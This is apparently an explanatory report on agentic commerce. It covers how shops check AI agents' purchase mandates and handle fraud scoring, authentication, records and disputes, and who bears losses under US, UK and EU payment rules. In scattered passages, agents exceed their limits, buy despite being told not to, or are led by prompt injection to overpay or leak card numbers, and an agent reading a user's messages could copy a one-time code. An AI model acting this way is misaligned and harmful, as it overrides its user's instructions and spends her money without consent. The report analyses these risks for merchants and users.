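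Merchants should put the terms that decide a purchase in the same place as the price. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues used automated rules to assess 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full cost of an order at only 18. With one of their two test programs, 178 merchants failed this check, 137 because of tax and 41 because of shipping. At most of the others, the program couldn't read the necessary pages or the rules couldn't decide. The rules were often too strict, and an AI model that reviewed 192 of their verdicts on prices and other terms confirmed only 62%, so more than 18 merchants probably have clear totals.

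If a shop lists shoes at $189 and mentions delivery and tax only at the last step, an agent with a firm $200 budget can't tell beforehand whether it can buy them. US sales tax depends on the delivery address, but the shop could give a full total as soon as the agent supplies a ZIP code. Other terms need to be clear too. One airline in the study promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one page and said on another that part of the fare was not refundable.

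Goodwin likewise advises merchants to present clear terms before the agent completes the purchase, ideally to the user, because the agent may never show her terms that appear elsewhere. In the flight example, the airline could send a warning about the one-hour connection along with the fare. The agent provider's software could then pause the purchase and prompt her to confirm.

Shops also have to let agents read the terms. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two programs that openly identified themselves as automated to 555 merchant websites, and neither could read the home page at 105 of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the sites had blocked the programs for identifying themselves. But a shop that keeps agents from reading its returns page will have trouble arguing that an agent accepted its returns policy.

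Finally, a shop should judge a mandate by how many bad orders it would have stopped. Let *u* be the share of agent orders that users don't want, and *f* the fraction of those that still fit the mandate. If every wanted order fits, the share of unwanted orders among those that pass is

*uf* / (1 − *u* + *uf*).

Suppose that 10% of orders are unwanted. If a detailed mandate lets through only one in ten unwanted orders, about 1% of the orders that pass are unwanted. A mandate with no limits lets them all through, so the share stays at 10% and the shop learns nothing about whether the user wants this order. The signature still helps show who granted the permission. For an expensive or final-sale item, however, a shop with an unlimited mandate should want the user to approve the actual cart.

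The numbers are invented, and *f* depends on the kind of mistake. A mandate for one exact pair of shoes would prevent nearly every purchase of the wrong product, but it would not help if a false claim had led the user to put that pair on the list.

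## Deciding to accept, ask the user or refuse, and keeping records

Once a shop has checked a mandate, it can accept the order, ask the user to confirm it, or refuse. Asking prevents some disputes, but it loses sales because some users never reply.

AP2 has error messages for some of these cases. If a mandate fails verification, the shop returns "invalid_credential". If the mandate is genuine but doesn't allow the order, it returns "invalid_mandate". Both errors are terminal, so the agent needs a different cart or a new mandate. If the shop can't evaluate a limit, the error is "unresolved_constraint", which can bring the user back to decide. None of these errors is meant for an order that passes every check but still looks suspicious. Shops handle those orders with the methods they already use against card fraud.

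### Fraud scores

Fraud-scoring software compares each order with past ones and estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent. The shop accepts orders with low scores, refuses those with high scores, and sends the rest for review by an employee or an extra identity check. The score may depend on whether the customer has used this device before, where the parcel is going, and how she types and moves the mouse.

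Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, points out that the industry developed these signals to catch impostors, and that many of the signals weaken or disappear when an agent shops. An agent's order may come from a data center, with no typing pattern. Until recently, an order like that usually came from a bot that the shop wanted to block. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* reports a similar warning, that systems tuned to human behavior will flag more and more legitimate orders. Suresh works for the payment processor Worldpay, and Chargebacks911 handles disputes for merchants. Both companies sell remedies, but the reasoning is sound.

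The software can also make the opposite mistake. An assistant in the user's own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, places orders from her usual device and home internet address, so the orders may get excellent scores even if they exceed her budget.

Shops could score agents separately once they can recognize them. Suresh suggests tracking each agent's average order, return rate and chargeback rate, which a processor can do across many merchants. In June, Visa (2026) announced an Agent Scoring service and an Agentic Registry. A good record is evidence about an agent's software, but it can't show whether the user gave permission. Suresh also notes that a trustworthy agent may still be bad for business if it returns too much of what it buys.

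### 3-D Secure and one-time codes

3-D Secure is a card industry standard for checking that an online buyer is the cardholder. Visa's version is called Visa Secure. A typical check has three steps:

1. The shop's side sends the issuer information about the order, the device and the connection, up to 150 items in all.
2. The issuer's software estimates the risk. If it is low, the purchase continues and the customer notices nothing.
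3. If the risk is higher, the issuer challenges the customer, for example by texting her a one-time code to enter.

According to FBT Gibbons, an agent that runs on a remote server fails both of the later steps. Its data-center address and lack of typing or screen activity trigger a challenge. It has no phone to receive the code and no fingerprint to scan, so the payment times out. Europe's rules on Strong Customer Authentication make this worse. Suresh writes that the current rules can prevent an agent's purchase from completing.

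It would be worse if the agent could answer, because the issuer would then record a successful check of the cardholder even though the cardholder was asleep. Some users let agents read their messages, and an agent with that access may be able to find the code and enter it.

FBT Gibbons describes two workarounds, neither designed for consumers' agents. One lets a merchant or payment platform start a 3-D Secure check while the cardholder is away, if it links the payment to an earlier one she authenticated. But if the agent has picked a shop she has never used, there may be no earlier payment to link to. The other is an exemption for corporate purchasing, including virtual cards. Approval rates vary because some issuers apply their rules more strictly than others.

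Even when the user answers a challenge herself, she generally sees only the merchant and the amount. She could notice a $260 charge when her limit was $200, but she couldn't tell that her agent had bought brogues she hadn't asked for.

### Passkeys

With a passkey, the user's device or password manager signs the payment instead, so an agent reading her messages has no code to copy. It signs only after she unlocks it, typically with her face or fingerprint.

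Visa (2026) announced on July 2 that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants, including lastminute.com and Frasers. More than 30 issuers are taking part, and all of the purchases used Visa Payment Passkeys to support compliance with the European rules. The announcement doesn't include the number of purchases or disputes, so it shows that the method can work but not how many bad orders it prevents. Visa's developer documentation requires a passkey tied to the consumer's device before a company first uses Visa's agent payment service. Visa (2026) also scheduled one of its 3-D Secure programs to close in September 2026 as part of its move toward passkeys.

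A passkey shows that the user approved the agent's limits if she used it when assigning the task, or the specific purchase if she used it at checkout, as in ChatGPT Wallet. Visa describes the European agents as acting within parameters the consumer defined, which leaves open whether the consumer also saw each cart. A shop should record which kind of approval it received.

### Bringing the user back

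Suppose a mandate requires free returns for 60 days, a custom limit that the shop's software doesn't recognize. The shop returns "unresolved_constraint". The agent then takes the finished cart to the trusted surface, where the user approves it. The shop receives closed mandates that carry her direct approval, as if she had been present from the start. A credential provider can also return "unresolved_constraint" when it can't evaluate a limit on the payment.

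If an order clearly fits the mandate but has a poor fraud score, AP2 lets the shop, the issuer or the credential provider challenge it through existing methods such as 3-D Secure. The user must answer the challenge on a trusted surface, so the purchase may have to wait until she is available.

Many shops will have to ask the user without AP2 support. They should use contact details they had for the user before the order. The message should show the items, the full price with delivery and tax, and the return terms. It should also say how long the shop will hold the goods, because a user who doesn't know the deadline could reply too late and lose the last pair in her size.

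Too many confirmations would defeat their purpose. A user who has to approve every box of printer paper will probably have stopped reading the requests by the time the agent tries to buy something more expensive, such as a printer.

### When asking pays for itself

Suppose a shop buys a coat for $340 and sells it for $400, a margin of $60. If the user disputes the charge and wins, the shop loses the coat and spends $25 on fees and staff time, losing $365 in total. Suppose also that 3% of agent orders end this way, and that asking the user to confirm reduces this to 0.5% of completed orders but loses the shop 10% of orders because users don't reply or change their minds.

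The expected profit per order is:

- **Without confirmation:** 0.97 × $60 − 0.03 × $365 = $47.25
- **With confirmation:** 0.90 × (0.995 × $60 − 0.005 × $365) ≈ $52.09

Asking therefore earns the shop about $4.84 more per order, even though it loses one sale in ten.

In general, let *m* be the margin, *L* the loss from a dispute, *d* the dispute rate without confirmation, *c* the rate with it, and *a* the share of orders that asking loses. Asking pays when

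*d* > *a* × *m* / (*m* + *L*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

For the coat, the break-even dispute rate is about 1.9%. If a detailed mandate brings the rate down to 1%, the shop earns $55.75 by accepting the order, and asking would cost it $3.66. A shop that can check mandates therefore gains mainly by knowing which customers it doesn't need to ask.

The result depends heavily on how many orders the shop loses by asking. At the original 3% dispute rate, asking is no longer worthwhile once the shop loses more than about 18% of orders. That could easily happen with tickets that go on sale at 3 a.m., when the user has left the purchase to her agent because she plans to be asleep.

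The decision depends more on how the seller's margin compares with the loss from a dispute than on the product's price. A $100 online course might have a margin close to $100 and cost the seller only $25 when it loses a dispute. At the same 10% and 0.5% rates, the break-even dispute rate is about 8.5%, so the seller should usually accept.

Refusing is rarely the most profitable choice. The coat shop would lose money on unconfirmed orders only if more than about 14% of them ended in a lost dispute. But this calculation leaves out the trouble a wrong purchase causes the user and the scrutiny a shop can face from its processor when its dispute rate rises. It also doesn't justify accepting an order the shop knows the user didn't allow.

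### A graded policy

A shop can't run this calculation for every order, and at first it won't know its dispute rate for each kind of agent. It could start with a table like this one and adjust the amounts as disputes come in. The dollar thresholds are illustrative. If an order fits two columns, the stricter one applies.

| Proof that arrives with the order | Up to $100 and easy to reverse | $100 to $1,000, or costly to reverse | Over $1,000, or impossible to reverse |
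|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved this cart | Accept | Accept | Accept if the fraud score is low |
| A detailed mandate signed with the user's own key | Accept | Accept | Ask |
| A detailed mandate signed by a trusted agent provider | Accept | Accept if the fraud score is low | Ask |
| A valid mandate with few or no limits | Accept if the fraud score is low | Ask | Ask |
| A recognized agent, but no mandate | Accept if the fraud score is low | Ask | Ask, and refuse if there is no reply |
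| No credential at all | Use the normal fraud score | Ask if an agent seems likely or the score is poor | Ask, and refuse if there is no reply |
| A credential that fails a check | Refuse, or ask if the shop can't resolve a limit | Refuse, or ask if the shop can't resolve a limit | Refuse, or ask if the shop can't resolve a limit |

The counterparty would accept the $199 sneaker purchase from AP2's example without asking the user, because the mandate names the exact product and a trusted provider signed it. If the same pair were final sale, it would stay in the middle column, because a user who dislikes it can't return it but can resell it. A personalized engraving might belong in the last column even at $80.

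The row for orders with no credential will apply most often, because most agent orders on Forter's network come through shops' normal pages. Many of these orders cost enough to fall in the middle column, and asking the user about every one could lose many good sales. A shop that has seen very few disputes from orders with no credential should raise the first threshold.

When a provider's key directory or a status service is offline, the shop doesn't know whether the credential is valid. It can retry the check or treat the order as if it had arrived without that credential, but it shouldn't treat an unfinished check as a pass.

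The same approach works for actions with no price. A mail service could let an agent archive messages without asking, but check with the user before the agent permanently deletes any. A bank could let an agent fill in an account application, but require the customer to verify her own identity before the account opens. If the user is a firm, the counterparty has to ask someone with the power to approve the deal.

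### Friendly fraud

Some cardholders authorize a purchase and later report it as fraud. The industry calls this friendly fraud, and Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) calls it first-party misuse. Visa processed 106 million disputes of all kinds in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026).

Many of these customers are simply confused. RapidCents' *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4* cites a Visa survey in which 35% of cardholders had mistaken a legitimate charge for fraud. Agents will probably make this mistake more common, because the user may never have heard of the shop her agent chose. The shop can help by using a recognizable name on card statements and sending an order confirmation directly to her.

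Suresh expects some customers to claim falsely that their agent acted without permission. A shop with no record of what the user allowed can't distinguish this from a genuine complaint, and Suresh writes that card issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

### What to keep

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from her account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. A retailer that required a mandate would have had a good chance of catching this, because the user never approved one for a purchase.

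Luitel also describes a US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026. It would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. But it wouldn't expressly require evidence that links the records of the different companies, so a shop would still have to keep its own:

| Record | What it helps prove | What it can't prove |
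|---|---|---|
| Open mandate | Someone with the signing key approved these limits | That the user read or understood them |
| Closed mandate from the agent | The agent's key approved this exact cart | Why the agent chose it |
| Signed cart | The shop offered these goods at this price | That the product description was true |
| Receipts | The shop and its processor accepted or rejected the mandates | That the user is happy with the goods |
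| Terms shown, with the date and version | What the agent could read before it ordered | That the agent told the user |
| Checks run, with times and results | What the shop knew when it accepted | Anything the checks didn't cover |
| User's confirmation, if any | Someone using her device or account approved this cart | Who was holding the device |

The shop should also keep proof of delivery and every public key it used to check a signature. An agent provider may replace its keys a month later, and without a copy of the old key, the shop would have trouble showing that the signature was valid.

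Shops have to save the mandates in their original encoded form, together with the entries the agent disclosed. Even a change in spacing would alter the hash, and nobody could then match the mandate to its receipt, so copying just the product, date and price into an order database is not enough.

The log of checks can also hurt the shop. If it shows that the software reported a $200 limit and the shop charged $260 anyway, the user can cite it as evidence that the shop had notice of the limit. The shop should act on warnings rather than stop keeping a log, since without one it will struggle to defend its valid orders too. The log is more convincing if the software makes later changes detectable, because the shop wrote it and has an interest in what it shows.

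AP2 leaves others to decide how long records must be kept. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, Visa's April 2026 rules for agent platforms require them to keep order confirmations for at least 120 days and a record of the cardholder's consent for as long as the relationship lasts. For a merchant, 120 days is too short. RapidCents reports that an issuer generally has 120 days from the date a transaction is processed to start a fraud dispute over an online purchase, so a shop that deleted its records on day 120 might not have them when a dispute arrived. Thirteen months is a more sensible minimum because, under Visa's rules on evidence, purchases up to a year old can help in a later dispute, though a lawsuit over an expensive order may come even later.

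### How AP2's records work in a dispute

AP2 sets out the following steps for checking the records after a dispute:

1. Verify the checkout mandate by the same rules the merchant used at the time of the purchase, including the signatures and the user's limits.
2. Compute the hash of the signed cart again, without relying on the stored value.
3. Check that the checkout receipt refers to the hash of the closed checkout mandate.
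4. Verify the payment mandate by the processor's rules, and check that it belongs to the same cart.
5. Check that the payment receipt refers to the hash of the closed payment mandate.

The mandates will usually have expired by then, so the reviewer has to check whether they were valid when the order was placed. The receipts help because they show when they were created.

Suppose the user who bought the $199 sneakers says she had asked for a different model. The shop's checkout mandate names the pair it shipped, which is strong evidence against her claim. If she says her limit was $150, the shop can't disprove it with the checkout mandate, which contains no price limit. Someone has to get the payment mandate, which shows a maximum of $200, from the processor, the credential provider, the network or the agent. If she says she told the agent that she needed running shoes, neither mandate helps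 to check her claim.

AP2 doesn't yet define how the parties should request records from one another. If requests are automated, it suggests using the cart's hash, which both closed mandates contain, as the reference number. A shop should agree on a process with its processor before it needs the records.

When an agent provider signs the mandate, the shop can prove that the provider vouched for the user's approval, but not what appeared on the user's screen. AP2's documentation therefore goes too far when it describes the verified records as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". A provider that wants to settle disputes about what the user saw should keep a copy of the approval screen.

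### Compelling Evidence 3.0

Visa's rules give merchants a more established defense against friendly fraud, called Compelling Evidence 3.0, which took effect in April 2023. It applies when a cardholder says that an online, mail or telephone purchase was fraudulent. The merchant has to find two earlier purchases that connect her to the disputed one. Under Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023), they must meet these conditions:

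- Both are between 120 and 365 days old, counting back from the dispute.
- Neither has an active fraud report or fraud dispute.
- Both are from the same merchant.
- At least two of four details match the disputed purchase: user ID, internet (IP) address, shipping address, and device ID or fingerprint. One of the two must be the internet address or the device.

*Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0*, from Verifi, a Visa company that handles disputes, adds that the purchases must use the same payment method and seller name. If the evidence qualifies, liability for the dispute moves to the issuer.

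RapidCents reports two changes for disputes processed since October 24, 2026. The earlier purchases may now come from more than one merchant, but the acquirer (the company that processes the merchant's card payments) can submit only purchases it handled. A device ID and a device fingerprint no longer count as two separate details.

These conditions are poorly suited to purchases made by agents. Suppose a user has bought shoes from the same shop twice in the past year on her laptop, and her agent now orders a third pair from a data center. Her account and shipping address match, but the internet address and device don't, so the evidence fails even though she is a returning customer. If the agent made the earlier purchases too, the internet address might match, but thousands of other users may share it. Many agents are also too new to have purchases that are 120 days old. Meta introduced Muse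 in September, so it has none in early December. And if the agent pays with its own token, the shop will need to ask its acquirer whether the token counts as the same payment method as her card.

In the United States, Visa has also automatically qualified some purchases for Compelling Evidence 3.0 through Visa Secure since October 2025, and has charged a fee for each success since April 2026. This could help with agents' orders that get through 3-D Secure, though many fail at that step.

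Even a successful defense shows only that the cardholder took part. Visa's rule also covers an "authorized person", but it isn't clear that a program qualifies as one. According to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, Visa's April rules hold the cardholder responsible for her agent's purchase as if she had made it herself, while denials of online purchases still go through the existing fraud category. A user who admits she sent the agent but says it bought the wrong shoes isn't really claiming fraud, so evidence of two old orders from her laptop does little to rebut her complaint.

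### Evidence and privacy

AP2 protects privacy by giving each company only the details it needs, so each company's records are incomplete. Linking the mandates by a hash is a good compromise, since the companies can keep their records separate and combine them only if there is a dispute.

By contrast, a shop that wants to use Compelling Evidence 3.0 has to keep internet addresses and device details for all its customers for a year, although few of them will ever dispute a charge. Storing only hashes of the internet addresses wouldn't hide much, because the older and still common kind has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a computer could try them all. It is safer for the shop to keep this information apart from its marketing data, restrict access to it and delete it on a fixed schedule.

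The most useful evidence of what the user wanted is usually her conversation with the agent, but it may also include private details such as her health or income, so a shop shouldn't collect it with every order. The agent provider could hash the conversation together with a random value and send the shop only the hash. In a dispute, the provider could disclose the relevant conversation and the random value to whoever decides it, and the hash would show that nobody had edited the text since the purchase. AP2 has no standard field for this hash. The provider would also need a rule for disclosing the conversation without the user's consent, because a user making a false claim would have reason to refuse.

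## Who bears the loss under present payment rules

How the agent paid determines which of these records matters in a dispute. Suppose the user whose agent spent $260 on shoes set her $200 limit in a private chat that the shop couldn't see, and she complains to her bank the next morning.

Under agency law, she probably owes the shop $260 if she had vouched for the agent. Payment rules separately determine whether her bank has to return the money and whether the bank can then recover it from the shop. A user may get a refund even if she owes the price, or have to sue to get her money back even if she owes nothing. Few people would sue over $260, so the payment rules will usually determine who bears the loss.

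| How the agent paid | Who pays first | Who probably pays in the end | What could change that | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | User | User | She had already told her bank that the agent could no longer pay | Settled for human helpers, inferred by lawyers for software |
| US credit card, and she calls the charge unauthorized | Issuer | User | The shop had seen the $200 limit, and she returned the shoes | Depends on state agency law, untested for AI agents |
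| US credit card, and she refuses the shoes | Issuer | Usually the shop | She kept or wore the shoes | The right is settled, but its use against an agent's choice is not |
| Bank transfer by a US firm | Firm | Firm | The bank skipped the agreed security procedure | Settled between the firm and its bank |
| Stablecoins through x402 | User | User | The shop agreed to a refund, or a court ordered one | No chargeback exists, but lawyers are less sure which consumer laws apply |
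| Card or account in the UK or EU | User, until her bank accepts her claim | Her bank or the shop if her consent stopped at $200, otherwise the user | Whether the bank had a record of the limit | The consent test is settled, its use for agents is not |

### US debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues it under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

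- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

The bank bears most of the loss from such a transfer. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, puts the consumer's share at $50 at most if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and $500 at most if she reports it within 60 days. After 60 days, the law sets no cap. To hold her liable for more, the bank must prove that she authorized the transfer.

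A consumer loses most of these protections when she gives someone else access to her account. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave an "access device", meaning a card, a code or another way into the account, until she tells her bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official comment, she is "fully liable" even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority she gave. If the user had lent her brother her debit card for a $200 pair of shoes and he had spent $260, she would bear the whole charge.

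Her claim against the bank doesn't depend on what the shop knew. Even if her brother had shown the shop a signed $200 limit, the bank wouldn't owe her a refund, and she would have to pursue the shop under agency law. Under agency law, she can end an agent's actual authority by telling the agent, but Regulation E protects her only once she has told her bank.

### Whether software is a "person"

Lawyers disagree about how clearly the exclusion applies to AI agents. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a user is responsible for what happens after she gives her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", unless the bank had notice that she had withdrawn permission or broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exclusion's application to agents uncertain, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that Regulation E provides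 no clear framework for these disputes. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to banks, asks whether an agent's purchase of 260 chicken nuggets with a debit card means the card has been stolen, and leaves the answer to each bank's lawyers.

The doubt arises because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and a program is neither. A user could therefore argue that the exclusion for a person she gave her card to doesn't cover her agent. But a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it, so the argument undermines her own claim. She bears the $260 loss in either case. If the program is only her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If the agent provider initiated it, the exclusion applies because the provider is an organization she gave access to.

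She has a better argument if the agent paid with its own token. Regulation E limits access devices to things the consumer can use to start a transfer, and a token that works only for the agent may not qualify. If it doesn't, she never furnished an access device to the provider, and the provider had no actual authority to spend $260. Her bank would reply that she supplied her card details to set up the token. It is hard to say which side would win. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles merchants' chargebacks, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

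Even a user who won that argument would have to show that she received no benefit. She can't do that if she keeps the shoes, so she should return them promptly.

Regulation E also lets consumers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, but that probably wouldn't help here, because the agent ordered shoes at $260 and the bank sent $260. The user would have a much stronger claim if the agent had agreed to pay $200 and the shop had taken $260.

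Prompt injection adds another uncertainty. If a thief tricks the agent into revealing the card number and then uses it, the transfer is almost certainly unauthorized, because the user never gave the thief access. But if planted text makes the agent overpay, the payment still comes from a program she willingly gave access to. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the open questions.

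An agent provider may have its own duties under Regulation E, where a "financial institution" can be a company that issues a consumer an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it doesn't hold her account. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) advises companies that build payment agents to consider the obligations of such institutions. A provider that issues its own payment card or code might therefore have to handle the user's complaint itself, while one that only stores her bank's card number probably wouldn't.

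### Unauthorized use of a US credit card

Regulation Z, which governs credit cards, has a broader test of authority. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorized use as use by someone other than the cardholder who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and the issuer must prove authority to charge more.

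The words "apparent authority" bring agency law into the test. Under the official interpretation of Regulation Z, state or other applicable law determines whether apparent authority exists. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., cited that interpretation in an opinion, published by FindLaw, about a company's American Express card that someone had used without actual authority.

The result therefore depends on what the shop could see. If the user linked the agent to her account at the shop and kept the $200 limit private, the agent probably had apparent authority, and she pays $260. If the shop received a signed $200 limit on the total charge and charged $260 anyway, it cannot rely on apparent authority. If she returned the shoes, she would then owe at most $50, and the issuer would try to recover the rest from the shop.

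With the same agent, shop and limit, a debit card user would probably have no claim against her bank, because the shop's knowledge doesn't matter under Regulation E. A credit card is therefore safer for a user who leaves an agent to shop alone, but only if the shop has notice of her limit. A standard AP2 purchase wouldn't give the shop that notice, because the price limit goes to the credential provider and the processor instead.

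Regulation Z also refers to use by a "person", so the argument about software comes up here too. The condition about benefits can be strict. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a Connecticut court ruled that a cardholder couldn't claim unauthorized use because he had received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The ruling applied even though a third person may have made the disputed charges.

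Firms get this protection as well. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, the liability rule covers business cards, even though Regulation Z generally applies only to consumer credit.

### Refusing what the agent bought

A consumer can also dispute a credit card charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. She doesn't have to claim that anyone lacked authority. The dispute usually proceeds as follows:

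1. She notifies the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.
2. The issuer investigates and has to reach a decision within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.
3. If the issuer accepts her claim, it credits her account.
4. The issuer recovers the money from the shop through a chargeback.

The shop delivered the exact pair the agent ordered, at the displayed price. That counts as delivery "as agreed" if the agent could make an agreement for the user. If it couldn't, there may be no agreement to compare the delivery with. Her simpler option is to send the shoes back unworn and say she never accepted them. Many shops would take them back anyway, so this right matters most for final-sale goods.

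Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice, and warns that a user who dislikes what her agent chose has an incentive to describe the problem as a failure of acceptance or delivery. Suresh is a little more optimistic, writing that merchants can often win when shoppers dispute an item because they dislike it and can't return it, although fighting each case costs money. Both are probably right about small orders, because defending even a good case can cost a merchant more than the sale is worth.

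Goodwin adds that large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of authorization disputes to the agent provider. Small merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to do this.

### How chargebacks divide the loss

An issuer that refunds a user often doesn't keep the loss. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, chargebacks typically leave issuers no worse off but cost merchants a good deal. Which company ends up paying depends on the complaint and on how the agent paid:

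| The user's complaint | Who usually bears the loss? |
|---|---|
| A thief used her card through an agent, with a properly issued token and authentication | The issuer |
| A thief's agent entered her card number on an ordinary checkout page, without authentication | The shop |
| The goods never arrived or were damaged | The shop |
| Her own agent misunderstood her or spent too much | Unsettled |

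The last row covers the $260 shoes. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, Birwadker, a Visa executive, describes the same problem with a user who asked for a blue bag and received a black one, and asks how the dispute process and the rules on compelling evidence would work. PYMNTS calls the scenario "still a work in progress".

According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, the public guides from Visa and Mastercard include neither a dispute code for agents nor a field for the contents of a mandate. The user and her issuer therefore have to fit her complaint into a category for fraud or for faulty goods. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* predicts that a consumer whose agent bought something too expensive may call the charge unauthorized, while the bank and merchant treat it as valid.

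The card networks also give cardholders rights beyond those in federal law, including zero liability for unauthorized charges. These rights cover debit cards too, but they don't help the user if her issuer concludes that she authorized the agent. She has no card chargeback rights for a transfer made directly from her bank account.

American Express has promised its own card members more protection. Suresh reports that in April 2026 the company launched Agent Purchase Protection, which backs purchases that registered agents make for them. The promise doesn't determine how much of a loss the merchant has to absorb.

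### What Visa's and Mastercard's rules add

Visa has written rules specifically for agents. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date their release to April 18, 2026. The current edition took effect on October 24, and Chargeflow summarizes the main requirements of its section 4.1.23:

- **Consent.** The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify her identity before its agent stores her card or acts on payment instructions. The instructions must have an expiration date.
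- **Processing.** The agent may use only the criteria that the cardholder set, and must pay with the token issued for it.
- **Repeated purchases.** The cardholder's consent continues until she changes or cancels it, or until it expires.
- **Responsibility.** The cardholder is responsible for any action that an "Agentic Payment Provider" takes.
- **Disqualification.** Visa may remove a provider from the program.

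An agent that pays $260 against a $200 limit breaks the processing rule, but the cardholder is still responsible for the payment under the responsibility rule.

The responsibility rule doesn't by itself settle who bears the loss. Visa describes its rulebook as governing the participation of its financial-institution clients, so the user isn't directly a party to it. TinyFish lists an acknowledgment of responsibility among the requirements, which could bring the rule into her contract with the provider. But a private rulebook can't remove her rights under Regulations E and Z, so a US issuer that receives her complaint still has to apply the federal tests.

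The rule also applies only to agent providers, and probably only to those in Visa's program. It may not cover an agent that fills in a saved card number on an ordinary checkout page, which is how many agents now shop. Chargeflow recommends that merchants cite the rule when a cardholder says her agent acted alone, but adds that the rule creates no new dispute procedure. The rule should help a merchant most when the payment used a proper token and the cardholder admits that she sent the agent.

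The user may still have a claim against her agent provider. Goodwin points out that following the network's rules probably protects a provider from network fines, but not from a customer who sues it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority she gave it. In the shoe example, she would naturally claim the extra $60.

Mastercard hadn't added comparable rules to its public Transaction Processing Rules when FBT Gibbons compared the networks after Visa's April change. Instead, it governs agents through programs such as Agent Pay. According to Chargeflow, Mastercard's published "rules of the road" for agents call for clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but don't assign liability.

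Mastercard expanded Agent Pay on September 30, 2026, and again announced nothing about disputes. The expansion includes a score, now being tested in the US, that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment. This could help a shop recognize agents that don't identify themselves. But for a $260 Mastercard purchase, the parties still have to use older rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes to work out who bears the loss.

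### Neither customer-initiated nor merchant-initiated

The older rules fit badly partly because they divide card payments into two classes. In a cardholder-initiated transaction, the user takes part as the payment happens. In a merchant-initiated transaction, such as a monthly subscription charge, the merchant charges a stored card under permission the user gave earlier.

A merchant-initiated charge must be traceable to an earlier payment in which the user took part. FBT Gibbons explains that Mastercard requires a Trace ID from that original payment to show that the user completed strong authentication. Visa's counterpart is the Original Transaction Identifier, which Visa says helps issuers confirm the customer's consent.

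Suppose the user tells her agent to buy a pair of sneakers as soon as a shop offers them for under $200. Nine days later, the agent finds them at a shop that has never charged her card. She isn't taking part in the payment, so it doesn't look cardholder-initiated. But the shop has no original payment from her to link a merchant-initiated charge to. FBT Gibbons reports that no network rule creates a separate class for this situation.

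The shop has a problem whichever label it uses. If it labels the payment cardholder-initiated, the issuer may ask for a code or fingerprint that the agent can't provide. If it labels the payment merchant-initiated, it lacks the link to an original payment that would normally help prove consent in a dispute. A signed mandate seems like a natural replacement for that original payment, because the user can authenticate when approving it, but the networks would have to agree to accept it.

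### Bank transfers by firms

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs business payment orders and all wire transfers in the United States. Every state and the District of Columbia has adopted it in nearly the same form. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure for checking that an order comes from the customer. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if the customer never authorized it.

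Suppose a firm gives its purchasing agent a key for signing payment orders and agrees with its bank that the bank will verify orders by checking the signature. The firm's instructions limit the agent to $200, but the agent sends an order for $260. The bank finds a valid signature and pays, and the firm bears the loss. The result would generally be the same if a prompt injection had made the agent send an order for $26,000.

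The firm can protect itself by making the limit part of the procedure. The bank might agree to check every order from the agent against a $200 maximum and to call a named employee about anything larger. If the bank then paid $260 without calling, it would have broken the procedure, and the firm would have a much better claim to its money. The firm could also argue that a procedure wasn't commercially reasonable if it let a program move a very large sum on one signature. It is still unclear how courts would judge such a procedure for an AI agent.

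Agency law, not Article 4A, determines whether the agent's order bound the firm, and so whether the supplier may keep the $260. But the supplier already has the payment and doesn't face a card chargeback, so the firm has to persuade it to return the money or sue.

### Stablecoins and x402

Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar each. x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an AI agent pay a website in stablecoins without human involvement. The website responds to the agent's request with a payment demand, using the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent sends back a signed payment, which settles instantly.

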